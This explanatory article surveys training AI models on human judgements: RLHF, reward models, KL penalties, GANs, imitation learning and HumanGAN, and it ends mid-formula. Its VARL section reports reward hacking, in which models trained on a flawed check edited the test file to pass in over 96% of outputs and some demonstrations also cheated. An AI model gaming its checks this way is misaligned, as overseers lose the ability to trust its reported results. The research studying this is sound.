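# Human evaluators as training signals in iterative AI development

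## What it means to train a model on human judgements

Training on human judgements is a way to build machine-learning systems for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. People assess a model's outputs, and a training procedure uses their assessments to update the model. The updated model then generates new outputs for people to judge, and the process repeats. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also lists applications in games, robotics and image generation.

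Developers train models on human judgements because judging an output is easier than specifying what makes it good, and often easier than producing it. Many readers who could not write a good summary of a legal dispute can still pick the better of two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several open language models, traces RLHF to such hard-to-specify problems.

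### One round, step by step

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) describes a model that OpenAI trained to write one-sentence summaries of Reddit posts. In an invented example, the writer of a post shares a flat with someone who has not paid rent for two months. Both names are on the lease, and the writer wants to know whether to tell the landlord.

The model computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, draws one in proportion to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Because the draws are random, two runs on the same post give two summaries:

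- A: "Flatmate owes two months' rent and we share the lease; should I tell the landlord?"
- B: "Having problems with my flatmate and looking for advice."

An evaluator, or rater, reads a post and two summaries of it, A and B, and picks A. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its probabilities. The model should become slightly more likely to write summaries like A and slightly less likely to write ones like B, both for this post and, if training goes well, for posts outside the training data.

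In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In this example, the situation is the post and the action is the whole summary. The reward is a number that scores the action, and training tries to raise the average reward. For language models, one reward usually covers the complete response, according to the online text of the RLHF Book. The evaluator's verdict on A therefore does not show whether "two months' rent" or "share the lease" led to it. Training has to determine that over many posts.

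### Signal and metric

A human judgement trains a model only when a procedure uses it to change the model's parameters. A training signal is information that determines how the parameters change, while an evaluation metric is a score that developers report. The same judgement can serve as either. When a chatbot shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the developer may train on the click or only count how often each version wins. Lambert writes in the chapter *Preference Data* that the use depends on the application.

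In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons between pairs of summaries to train a model, and used human comparisons again to evaluate the result. For the evaluation, each model summarised posts from a separate validation set, and people compared its summaries with human-written ones. The field's usual metric was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, but the team regarded it as a rough proxy for quality.

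A metric can become a training signal without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the developers train ten versions of the summariser, keep the one with the highest win rate, and start the next ten from there. The score isn't used to calculate changes to the parameters, but it determines which parameters are kept. After twenty such rounds, the model has been shaped by whatever raises the score, including any quirk that evaluators happen to like. According to Lambert, labs ordinarily "hillclimb" on their evaluations in this way, and outsiders cannot know which public tests a lab used for training and which it held back. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) defines evals as methods to "measure and improve" a system, which covers both measurement and training.

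Choosing the version with the highest score also makes that score a biased measurement. Lambert reports that most post-training evaluations in one open project, Olmo 3, had standard deviations between 0.25 and 1.5 points even when nothing in the set-up changed. If the standard deviation is 1 point and ten versions are equally good, the highest of their scores will by chance be about 1.5 points above the true level on average. A developer who reports that score will tend to overstate the model's quality. Scoring the chosen version again, with posts and evaluators that played no part in the choice, would correct this bias.

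### The forms a judgement can take

Picking the better of two summaries is one option among several, and each form gives the training procedure different material.

A demonstration is a summary that a person writes for the model to imitate. Every word is a target, so each demonstration provides a lot of training signal. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which presents a tool for collecting feedback, describes using a demonstration either to train the policy to reproduce the text or as an example with the highest possible reward when fitting a reward model. But the person writes without reference to the model's output, so a demonstration holds no information about the model's mistakes. It also doesn't mark which of its features matter. A model trained to imitate it is trained to copy a habit of starting with "So" as much as the mention of the lease. Kaufmann and colleagues add that learners of this kind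 struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

To make a correction, the evaluator edits what the model wrote, for example by adding the unpaid rent to summary B. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change that makes the new version preferable to the old, so one edit provides both a text to imitate and a comparison in which the better version is known. The edited summary can still be poor, because an evaluator in a hurry may fix the worst fault and leave the others.

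A comparison, the choice of answer A over answer B, is quick to make but carries at most one bit of information. It doesn't record how much better A is, why the evaluator preferred it, or whether either answer is good. Lambert points out that every answer on offer may be wrong and the "chosen" one merely better than the others. Because the reason is missing, a reward model can credit the wrong feature, a problem Kaufmann and colleagues describe. If the preferred summaries in the data also happen to be longer, for example, a comparison doesn't show whether the evaluator chose a summary for its length or its content. Some interfaces do ask how much better the preferred answer is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, then reduced the result to a binary choice for training.

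An evaluator rates a summary on its own, for example by scoring it 4 out of 5 or giving it a thumbs up or down. Unlike a comparison, a rating indicates how good the summary is in absolute terms. But evaluators don't share a standard, so one may give a 4 where another gives a 3, and the same evaluator may grow stricter as the summaries improve. According to Lambert, developers mostly train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supplementary data.

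A written comment such as "Doesn't mention that he is on the lease too" identifies the fault and implies the remedy, but it has to be converted into a number or a target text before it can be used to update a model's parameters. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model rewrote summaries in response to people's comments, and the researchers then fine-tuned a model on the best rewrites. With 100 comments, the resulting summaries beat human-written ones in 51% of comparisons, give or take 5 points, against 44% for a model fine-tuned on the initial, unrevised summaries. The experiment covers only one task, but the model roughly tied with human writers after training on very little feedback.

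User behaviour, such as copying a summary, asking for another, or closing the page, is the cheapest form of feedback to collect. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as implicit because it is a by-product of actions people take for their own purposes. It is plentiful and comes from real use, but its cause is uncertain. A reader may have closed the page because the summary was useless or because it answered the question.

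### Why a verdict is not a gradient

Most neural network training follows a gradient. The gradient of a score is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the score would change if that parameter alone increased slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that improves the score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

Demonstrations fit this scheme directly. The score is the (log) probability that the model assigns to the human-written summary. The model computes that probability from its parameters through a long chain of smooth operations, so calculus gives the slope of each.

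A human verdict can't be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters, for two reasons. First, a small change to one parameter shifts the model's probabilities smoothly, but the printed summary either stays the same or switches to a different word. Second, a person can rate a summary 4 out of 5 but can't say how that rating would change if one parameter among a billion rose by 0.001. Testing the parameters one at a time would take a billion judgements for a single training step, whereas Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons for their whole project.

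One solution is to estimate the gradient from many verdicts. Suppose the model has a single parameter θ and can write only two summaries of the post, A and B. It writes A with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), and p is currently 0.5. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, so the average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The evaluator cannot supply that slope, but we can use the model to compute the slope of the log probability of whichever summary it wrote, which is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying this slope by the reward gives 0.5 when the model writes A and 0 when it writes B. Each happens half the time, so the product averages 0.25, which is the slope of the average reward.

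This is the policy gradient. Lambert presents it as the product of the direction in parameter space that makes an output more likely and a number for how good the output was. The person provides only the number. Any single estimate is noisy, as the jump between 0.5 and 0 shows, and a standard remedy is to subtract a baseline such as the average reward. With a baseline of 0.5, both summaries in the example give exactly 0.25, which removes the noise. With billions of parameters and countless possible summaries, some noise remains, so the method needs a great many judgements. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it usually impractical for people to supply rewards this way because it takes too much effort, learning stalls while the system waits for an answer, and people find it hard to assign numbers consistently.

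### Fitting a model to the verdicts

The alternative is to fit a differentiable model to the judgements and use its predictions in place of the evaluator's answers. Such models include discriminators, which learn to tell human-made examples from generated ones, and reward models, which learn to predict how people would score an output.

Comparisons pose an obvious difficulty for a reward model, since it has to output a score and no evaluator ever gave one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Give each summary a score r. Then

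P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, that an evaluator prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 2 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

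Fitting estimates the scores from the evaluators' choices. The penalty on the reward model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the evaluator's actual choice. In the example, if the evaluator picks A, the penalty is 0.31 and the update widens the gap a little. If the evaluator picks B, the penalty is 1.31 and the update, now nearly three times as large, narrows the gap. Over thousands of comparisons, the scores settle at the values that best predict the choices.

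The formula assumes that one number per summary can account for people's choices. This assumption fails if evaluators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce all three preferences. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course based on the book, lists such cycles among several departures from the theory, along with preferences that change over time and the use of one scale for qualities as different as honesty, tone and length. The formula also doesn't distinguish between one person's inconsistency and disagreement among evaluators. A figure of 73% could describe one evaluator who wavers or a group in which 27% firmly prefer B.

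A reward model takes finished text as input, so gradients cannot flow from its score back through the sampled words to the language model that produced them. RLHF therefore usually combines a reward model with a policy gradient. The reward model scores large numbers of new summaries without a person present, and the policy gradient turns those scores into parameter changes.

### The KL penalty

A policy in pursuit of reward can wander a long way from the text it started with, into summaries unlike any that the evaluators judged. The common restraint is a KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Training then maximises

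r(summary) − β × log(p_new/p_ref)

where p_new is the probability that the current policy gives the summary and p_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the logarithm is the KL divergence. Suppose a summary has a reward of 2 and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as the reference model was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the summary counts for 1.7. A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point.

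Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, and to discourage the policy from settling on a single stock answer. The penalty has since become less common. Lambert notes that many developers switch it off when the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. A reward model trained on human judgements is easier to fool than such a check, so there is more reason to keep the penalty when using one.

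### Questions to ask of any arrangement

Arrangements for training on human judgements differ widely in their machinery, but four questions apply to all of them.

- What does the judge see? An evaluator who reads only the summaries, without the post, cannot catch an invented fact. A discriminator compares outputs with human examples and may never receive an opinion on quality at all.
- Does anyone update the judge? A reward model fitted to last month's summaries may score this month's badly, because the policy has moved on. People change too, with practice, fatigue or new instructions.
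- What does the model converge to? Perfect imitation would reproduce the whole spread of human summaries, the dull ones included. Pure pursuit of reward ends with all the probability on the top-scoring summary. With a KL penalty the optimum lies between: each summary's reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1. If the reference model writes two summaries equally often, a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.5 make the better one about seven times as likely as the other.
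- How many judgements does it cost? The 64,832 comparisons for the summariser took thousands of hours of evaluators' time. For commercial preference data, Lambert treats a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, and expects buyers to throw out much of the early material.

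## How a discriminator turns human examples into a training signal

Once a discriminator has learned to tell human-made examples from a generator's outputs, its scores can train the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. People provide only the examples and don't read or compare the generator's outputs, except in variants such as HumanGAN, covered in the next section, where people replace the discriminator.

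Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested it on images of digits, faces and everyday objects. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. A pair of models trained this way is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN.

### The objective and the training loop

The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an output G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes an output x and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x is a human example. Both models train on the same quantity:

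V = average of log D(x) over human examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated outputs

V is high when human examples score near 1 and generated outputs score near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, which makes this a minimax game: the generator minimises the highest V that any discriminator could reach. One cycle has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of human examples and a batch of generated outputs, and label each item by its origin.
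2. Move D's parameters a small step in the direction that raises V.
3. Hold D fixed, generate a new batch, and move G's parameters a small step in the direction that lowers V.

No one has to label the items by hand, because the program knows where each one came from. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step, but used one in their experiments because it took the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion in every cycle would take too much computation, and with a finite set of examples it would overfit.

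For images, the discriminator provides a gradient, which a human judge cannot. Pixel values are continuous, so we can calculate how D's score would change with a small change in each pixel, and from that, with a small change in each of G's parameters. This doesn't work for text, since words are discrete. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists the policy gradient as one possible solution. With this method, the discriminator's score serves as a reward, as a reward model's score does in RLHF.

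### The optimal discriminator

Suppose that people produce a certain output 30% of the time and the generator produces it 10% of the time. In a mixture of 100 human examples and 100 generated ones, the output appears about 40 times, and 30 of those copies are human. The best possible score for it is therefore 30/40, or 0.75. In general, if ρ(x) is the probability that a person produces x and π(x) is the probability that the generator does,

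D*(x) = ρ(x)/(ρ(x) + π(x))

The same formula follows from the objective. The output x contributes ρ log D + π log(1 − D) to V. The slope of this contribution with respect to D is ρ/D − π/(1 − D), which is zero when D = ρ/(ρ + π).

This score measures how common an output is among people relative to the generator, and quality doesn't enter into it. Take the post about the flatmate who owes rent, and suppose that only two summaries are possible. People write A, which mentions the debt, 30% of the time, and the vague B 70% of the time. The optimal scores depend on how often the generator writes A:

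| Generator writes A | D*(A) | D*(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 1.00 |

When the generator writes A 10% of the time, A scores higher than B, so training makes A more common. At 60%, A scores lower than B, so training makes it rarer. The two scores are equal only at 30%, where the generator matches the human frequencies. A reward model would give A the same score however often the generator wrote it, whereas a retrained discriminator lowers the score of anything the generator overproduces.

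Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, in general, when the discriminator is optimal, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between ρ and π. This divergence is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. In the example, V is −1.32 when the generator writes A 10% of the time and reaches its minimum of −1.39 at 30%. Ideally, training therefore ends in exact imitation, with the discriminator scoring every output 0.5. The generator would still write the vague summary 70% of the time, even if every reader preferred the other one.

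The proof assumes that both models can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum before each generator update. Neither is true of real networks, and GAN training often fails.

### Mode collapse and vanishing gradients

In mode collapse, the generator produces only a few kinds of output although the human examples contain many. In the table, if D stays fixed at the scores in the first row, the generator's best response is to write A every time, because 0.75 is more than 0.44. Once D adjusts to those outputs, its scores are those in the last row, and the generator's best response is to write B every time. The generator can keep alternating without ever settling on 30%.

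Goodfellow's tutorial explains mode collapse by the order of the two optimisations. If the discriminator always adapts to the generator, the best generator reproduces the human distribution. If the generator adapts last, to a fixed discriminator, its best strategy is to produce only the single highest-scoring output. Alternating small steps should approximate the first case but often behaves like the second. Complete collapse is rare, but partial collapse, such as many pictures of the same dog, is common. One remedy is to show the discriminator a whole batch at a time, so that it can detect outputs that are too similar. Another, the unrolled GAN, accounts for the discriminator's next several updates when updating the generator.

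A discriminator can also be too accurate to be useful. Suppose D applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), to a raw score s. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to s is −D. If the generator is poor and D is 0.001 for its output, the slope is only −0.001, so the generator barely improves. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D instead. The slope of log D is 1 − D, or 0.999 here, and the equilibrium is the same.

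This substitution only partly solved the problem. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) pointed out that a generator fed with 100 random numbers can reach only a thin, 100-dimensional slice of the space of possible images. Real images probably occupy a thin slice too, and two such slices hardly ever overlap. They proved that a perfect discriminator then exists and that its score is flat almost everywhere, so it doesn't show which way to change an image. They also trained an image generator for up to 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator reached 100% accuracy, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even though the images looked remarkably good. Finally, they showed that maximising log D replaces the vanishing updates with unstable ones.

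Researchers disagreed about how strong a discriminator should be. Goodfellow argued in the tutorial that it should be as accurate as possible, since only the optimal discriminator estimates the ratio of ρ to π correctly, and that developers should change the generator's objective if gradients vanish. For text, a different problem arises when the discriminator scores every output close to zero, because the rewards are then nearly equal and subtracting the baseline leaves almost no policy gradient.

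### Imitating sequences of actions

In many tasks, each action changes the situation for the next. The simplest way to learn such a task from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. But a small mistake can take the policy into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another, so errors can compound.

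*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, a method that uses a discriminator to match a policy's occupancy measure to the demonstrator's. The occupancy measure records how often a policy enters each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. In each cycle, the policy acts in the environment, the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's situation-action pairs from those in the demonstrations, and a policy gradient step makes demonstrator-like pairs more frequent. The policy scores badly for entering situations that are unusual in the demonstrations, so training also corrects the earlier actions that led to them.

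Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The demonstrators were policies they had already trained with each task's true objective, not people. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk, behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance, while GAIL equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried. On one simpler task, Reacher, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL generally reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it required about as much interaction with the environment as training the demonstrators had.

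### The link to inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and infers a cost function, the negative of a reward, that would explain them. In the maximum-entropy version, the probability that a demonstrator produces a sequence of actions τ is

p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z

where c is the cost and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Demonstrators may behave suboptimally under this model, but a sequence that costs 1 more is about 2.7 times rarer.

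Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved that GAN training can be equivalent to this kind of inference. The equivalence has three conditions:

- It must be possible to compute the probability q(τ) that the generator gives to its own output. Language models meet this condition, while the original image generators did not.
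- The discriminator must have the form D = p/(p + q), with the known value of q filled in, so that training has to estimate only the cost and Z.
- The generator must minimise the average of log(1 − D) − log D, which combines the original objective with the substitute that maximises log D.

Under these conditions, the discriminator's gradient is the same as the gradient for fitting the cost function in guided cost learning, a sampling-based method of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The generator is then trained to produce outputs with low cost and a wide spread (high entropy).

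In the earlier example, D is 0.75 when q is 0.1. Solving 0.75 = p/(p + 0.1) gives p = 0.3, the human frequency. With Z set to 1, the cost of A is −log 0.3, or about 1.2. As the generator improves, D falls to 0.5 but the cost remains 1.2, so one can keep the cost function and use it to train another policy. GAIL uses an ordinary discriminator without q. Finn and colleagues point out that its cost function therefore stays implicit and cannot be recovered, and that GAIL discards the discriminator after training.

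However, a recovered cost is reliable only if people do better things more often. People write the vague summary B 70% of the time, so it would have a cost of about 0.4 and count as the better of the two.

### A discriminator trained in advance

A GAN discriminator learns from demonstrations of one task and the outputs of one generator. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a reusable discriminator called POLAR. They collected outputs from many language models and trained a reward model on sets of three answers to the same prompt, two from one language model and one from another. Using the Bradley–Terry formula, they trained it to score the two answers from the same language model higher as a pair than the mixed pair. This stage needs no human judgements.

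The next stage of POLAR's training requires people to rank three answers to each prompt. The reward model then learns to score the best answer paired with the second-best above the best paired with the worst. During policy training, POLAR compares each new answer with a reference answer written by a person or a strong model, and gives a higher reward the closer the two are. POLAR therefore combines discrimination, rankings and references, and it stays fixed as the policy improves.

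Dou and colleagues tested whether POLAR could pick the second-best answer over the third-best when it had the best as a reference. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions, compared with 54.8% for existing reward models, and 85.5% compared with 57.9% on creative writing. The researchers also gave the existing models the reference if it improved those models' results.

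An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system, shows how much each part contributes to policy training. The policy, InternLM3-8B, started with an average of 56.5 points on 20 benchmarks. Training it against a conventional reward model fitted to the same rankings raised the average to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the discrimination stage raised it to 63.2. Learning to tell models apart thus accounts for a little over a third of the total gain. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers left it at 56.4, so the improvement did not come from the references alone.

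### Adding a correctness check

Imitation and correctness pull apart in tasks such as programming. A model that trains only on whether its code passes tests may produce working code that no programmer would want to maintain, and a model that imitates programmers may produce code that looks right and fails. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two signals in a method called VARL. The reward for an output y to a prompt x is

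reward = (1 if y passes the check, otherwise 0) × D(φ(y), x)

where φ is a feature map, a procedure that extracts the aspects of y that the discriminator compares. A bug fix that passes its tests and has a discriminator score of 0.8 earns 0.8. One that passes with a score of 0.3 earns 0.3, and one that fails earns nothing, however human it looks.

Multiplying by D itself keeps every reward between 0 and 1. Adversarial training often uses the log odds of D instead, but that would turn the score of 0.3 into −0.85, so a correct fix with that score would get a lower reward than a failed one.

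The feature map matters because a discriminator will use any difference that separates the two sources, even a trivial one. When Damani and colleagues gave it the raw text of stories, it relied heavily on their length. The generator's stories then swung between long and short as the two models reacted to each other, and the stories got worse. In the main version, an AI model first condensed each story into a description of features such as plot, style and tone, and the discriminator saw only that description. Training became more stable and the rewards rose. The other two tasks used simpler maps that removed the model's reasoning and kept its final answer.

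Damani and colleagues took several precautions against common problems with GANs. They trained the discriminator on a mixture of recent and older outputs to counter the cycling of mode collapse. To keep it from becoming too strong, they stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%, although Goodfellow advised against limiting the discriminator. They trained it only on outputs that had passed the check, because its scores have no effect on the rest. They report that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

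VARL was tried on three tasks. In bug fixing, the demonstrations were 22,000 human-written fixes for faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65%, about the same share as training on the tests alone achieved, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained on the tests alone learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.

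Story writing has no objective check, so an AI judge compared each story with a human one instead. A different, stronger AI judge then evaluated the results. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the first judge's verdicts alone gave a slightly higher win rate but a much narrower range of stories. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. A 22% win rate is still far below the 50% that would indicate equal quality, and the win rates depend on an AI judge's preferences.

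The third task had a deliberately flawed check. The model had to combine a few integers to reach a target number, but it could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of outputs. Training on the flawed check alone led to cheating in more than 96% of outputs, even with a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues say the penalty didn't prevent cheating because it works word by word, and a cheating answer can reuse most of the wording of an honest one.

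The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's o4-mini model, not from people, and 10% of them also cheated. The method can tolerate some bad examples because of how an optimal discriminator scores answers. If 90% of the generator's passing answers cheat, the discriminator gives a cheating answer 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one 0.9. Honest attempts then get a higher average reward even if only one in five succeeds, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, which is more than 0.1. This doesn't explain why cheating fell to 1%, though, because exact imitation would have kept it near 10%.

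Damani and colleagues also trained models on the discriminator's score without the check. In bug fixing, these models learned to make small edits but fixed no more programs than before. Every demonstration shows the size of an edit, but the discriminator evidently did not learn to predict whether the edited program would work when run. This result may not hold for every task. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), Cai and Provilkov trained a reasoning model and a critic against each other using only expert demonstrations, and Damani and colleagues call the resulting performance strong.

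### A summary better than any person has written

Suppose a generator writes a summary of the flatmate post that is clearer and more complete than any person would write. The probability ρ that a person would write it is zero, so the optimal discriminator gives it a score of 0/(0 + π) = 0 and classifies it as certainly fake. A summary so bad that nobody would write it gets the same score, so under the ideal theory, training removes both.

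Real discriminators are less strict because they have to generalise. Almost any new summary, even an ordinary human one, is absent from a finite set of examples, so a discriminator that rejected everything new would be useless. Ho and Ermon make the same point about actions, noting that exact matching would forbid every situation missing from the demonstrations. But generalisation doesn't guarantee that an excellent summary will score well, since its excellence may be what distinguishes it from the human examples.

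A feature map makes it easier to predict where the generator can improve on human examples. If the discriminator receives only a summary's length, tone and level of detail, it compares how often people and the generator produce each combination of those features. A new summary can score 0.5 if both produce its combination equally often, and it can still be better in any respect the map omits, such as factual accuracy. If the map included accuracy, the discriminator would penalize the generator for being more accurate than people. Similarly, Ho and Ermon note that in older imitation methods that compare a fixed set of features, a policy can outperform the demonstrator on every cost function built from those features without behaving like the demonstrator.

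Leaving a quality out of the map allows the generator to improve that quality but doesn't reward it for doing so. In VARL, the correctness check provides that reward. If people write accurate summaries 80% of the time, a generator can match their style and still get a higher reward by being accurate 95% of the time. The experiments by Damani and colleagues don't show VARL outperforming people in this way. In bug fixing, 35% of VARL's programs still failed their tests, and in story writing, human stories won most of the comparisons.

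## Putting a person in the discriminator's place

A listener can accept a synthetic voice as human even if no speaker ever sounded quite like it. An optimal discriminator would reject that voice, because the discriminator's score depends on how often people produce a sound. Asking people directly avoids this problem but brings back the difficulty that a human verdict has no gradient.

### Interactive evolution

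In interactive evolution, which dates from the 1980s, a program creates a set of candidates, such as a dozen abstract pictures, and a person picks the ones they like. The program discards the rest, makes new candidates by randomly altering or mixing the survivors, and shows the person the results. This process needs no gradient. Takagi (2002) surveyed the field in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and defined it by its reliance on subjective human evaluation. People have used the method to fit hearing aids, blend coffee and compose pictures of criminal suspects.

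The main limit is user fatigue. Developers typically restrict a session to 10 to 20 generations of 10 to 20 candidates each, so one person supplies a few hundred judgements at most. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) describes crowdsourcing as one remedy. On the website Picbreeder, for example, people continue evolving pictures that others have started.

Another remedy is to start with a model that already produces reasonable candidates. In *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018), users evolve the latent code of a GAN, the list of numbers that the generator turns into an image. The GAN was trained on one class of images, so almost any code gives a plausible picture. The user's choices steer the output by changing the code, but they don't train the generator, whose parameters stay fixed.

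Some recent systems replace the person, such as *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025), which uses language models as judges to automate the scoring that people do in interactive evolution. *EvoMaestro* (2026) keeps experts involved but doesn't make them score every candidate. Language models write and revise a population of programs, while the experts compare noteworthy programs, give guidance in plain language, combine promising ideas and remove unproductive ones.

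### How HumanGAN turns answers into a gradient

Choosing between candidates shows which is better, but the next random change may still go in any direction. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) replaced the discriminator of a GAN with crowdworkers who listened to synthetic speech, and used their answers to estimate a direction of improvement for training the generator.

The generator's output x = G(z) is now a sound, and D(x) is the degree to which people accept it as natural, from 0 to 1. Training maximises the total acceptance of N generated sounds:

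V = D(G(z₁)) + D(G(z₂)) + … + D(G(z_N))

The GAN objective has a term for human examples, but this one doesn't, so the method needs no recordings of real speech in principle.

Calculus still shows how the sound changes with each of G's parameters. But the slope of acceptance with respect to the sound has to come from people, and Fujii and colleagues estimated it with a method called natural evolution strategies:

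1. Generate a sound x.
2. Draw a random perturbation Δx, with a standard deviation of σ in each dimension, and synthesise two altered sounds, x + Δx and x − Δx.
3. Ask a listener which of the two is more natural, on a five-point scale. Convert the answer to a number ΔD, which is 1 if x + Δx is much more natural, 0 if they are equal and −1 if x − Δx is much more natural. The two intermediate answers count as 0.5 and −0.5.
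4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with R different perturbations, and combine the answers:

slope of D at x ≈ 1/(2σR) × (ΔD₁ × Δx₁ + … + ΔD_R × Δx_R)

Each perturbation's weight is proportional to how much the listener preferred it to its opposite, and is negative if the listener preferred the opposite. Suppose a sound has two dimensions, σ is 1, and the true slope is (0.25, 0), so only the first dimension matters. With a perturbation of (1, 1), acceptance differs by 0.5 between the two versions, and half of 0.5 × (1, 1) is (0.25, 0.25). With a perturbation of (1, −1), the difference is also 0.5, and the result is (0.25, −0.25). The average is (0.25, 0), the true slope.

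The standard form of this estimator divides by σ², while Fujii and colleagues' printed formula divides by σ. The two agree at σ = 1.0, the value they used. At any other value they differ only in the size of the estimated gradient, so a different step size would compensate.

Listeners judge changes in the sound, so the number of comparisons depends on how many dimensions the sound has, not how many parameters the generator has. But the method works only for outputs that a program can alter by small amounts, which rules out text.

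### What the listeners accepted

Fujii and colleagues tested the method on a single vowel, the Japanese /a/. They took recordings of 199 female speakers, represented each recording's spectrum with 513 numbers, and compressed these to the two dimensions along which the speakers varied most. They rescaled both dimensions so that the real voices had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A program could synthesise a one-second vowel from any point in this plane.

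Before training anything, the researchers divided the plane into a grid and asked 96 listeners to rate how natural the sounds were, collecting at least five ratings for each grid point. The listeners accepted a wider range of sounds than the real speakers covered. An ordinary GAN that imitated the recordings perfectly would therefore miss some of the sounds people accept, and more recordings of the same kind wouldn't help.

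The training run used 100 generated sounds, five perturbations of each and four updates, which makes 2,000 comparisons if one listener judges each pair. Listeners' ratings of the generator's sounds rose over the four updates. They also rose for sounds made from random numbers that the training hadn't used, so the improvement wasn't limited to the 100 training sounds.

This was an easy test. The generator had only two hidden layers of four units each, and the researchers redrew its initial parameters until its sounds covered the parts of the plane that listeners had already rated highly. The experiment shows that a crowd's answers can move a generator towards more acceptable sounds, but not that they could do so from an arbitrary start.

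Fujii and colleagues needed this careful start to avoid two problems that also affect GANs. If the first sounds are far from anything speech-like, both altered versions are equally bad, the listener answers "equal", and the estimated slope is zero. If the first sounds cluster around the most acceptable point, the generator undergoes mode collapse. Listeners can't hear the difference if the perturbation size, σ, is very small, and the estimate becomes inaccurate if σ is very large. The team tried several values and chose 1.0.

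### Two successors

Practical speech synthesis has to produce the sound a user requests, so Ueda, Fujii and colleagues (2021), in *HumanACGAN*, gave the generator a label, /i/ or /e/, along with the random numbers. Listeners judged which sound in each altered pair was more natural and which sounded more like the requested vowel. The update added the slopes estimated from these two judgments, with double weight on the second. The run used 50 sounds, five perturbations and four updates, or 1,000 pairs and 2,000 answers. Both kinds of rating rose, but the researchers state that mode collapse, vanishing gradients and difficulty scaling up remained.

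The collapse follows from the objective. V is highest when every output sits at the single most acceptable point, so a generator that trains for long enough should lose its variety. Ueda, Takamichi and colleagues (2023), in *HumanDiffusion*, replaced the maximisation with a random walk. Each step changes a sound x to

x + (ε²/2) × (slope of log D at x) + ε × (random noise)

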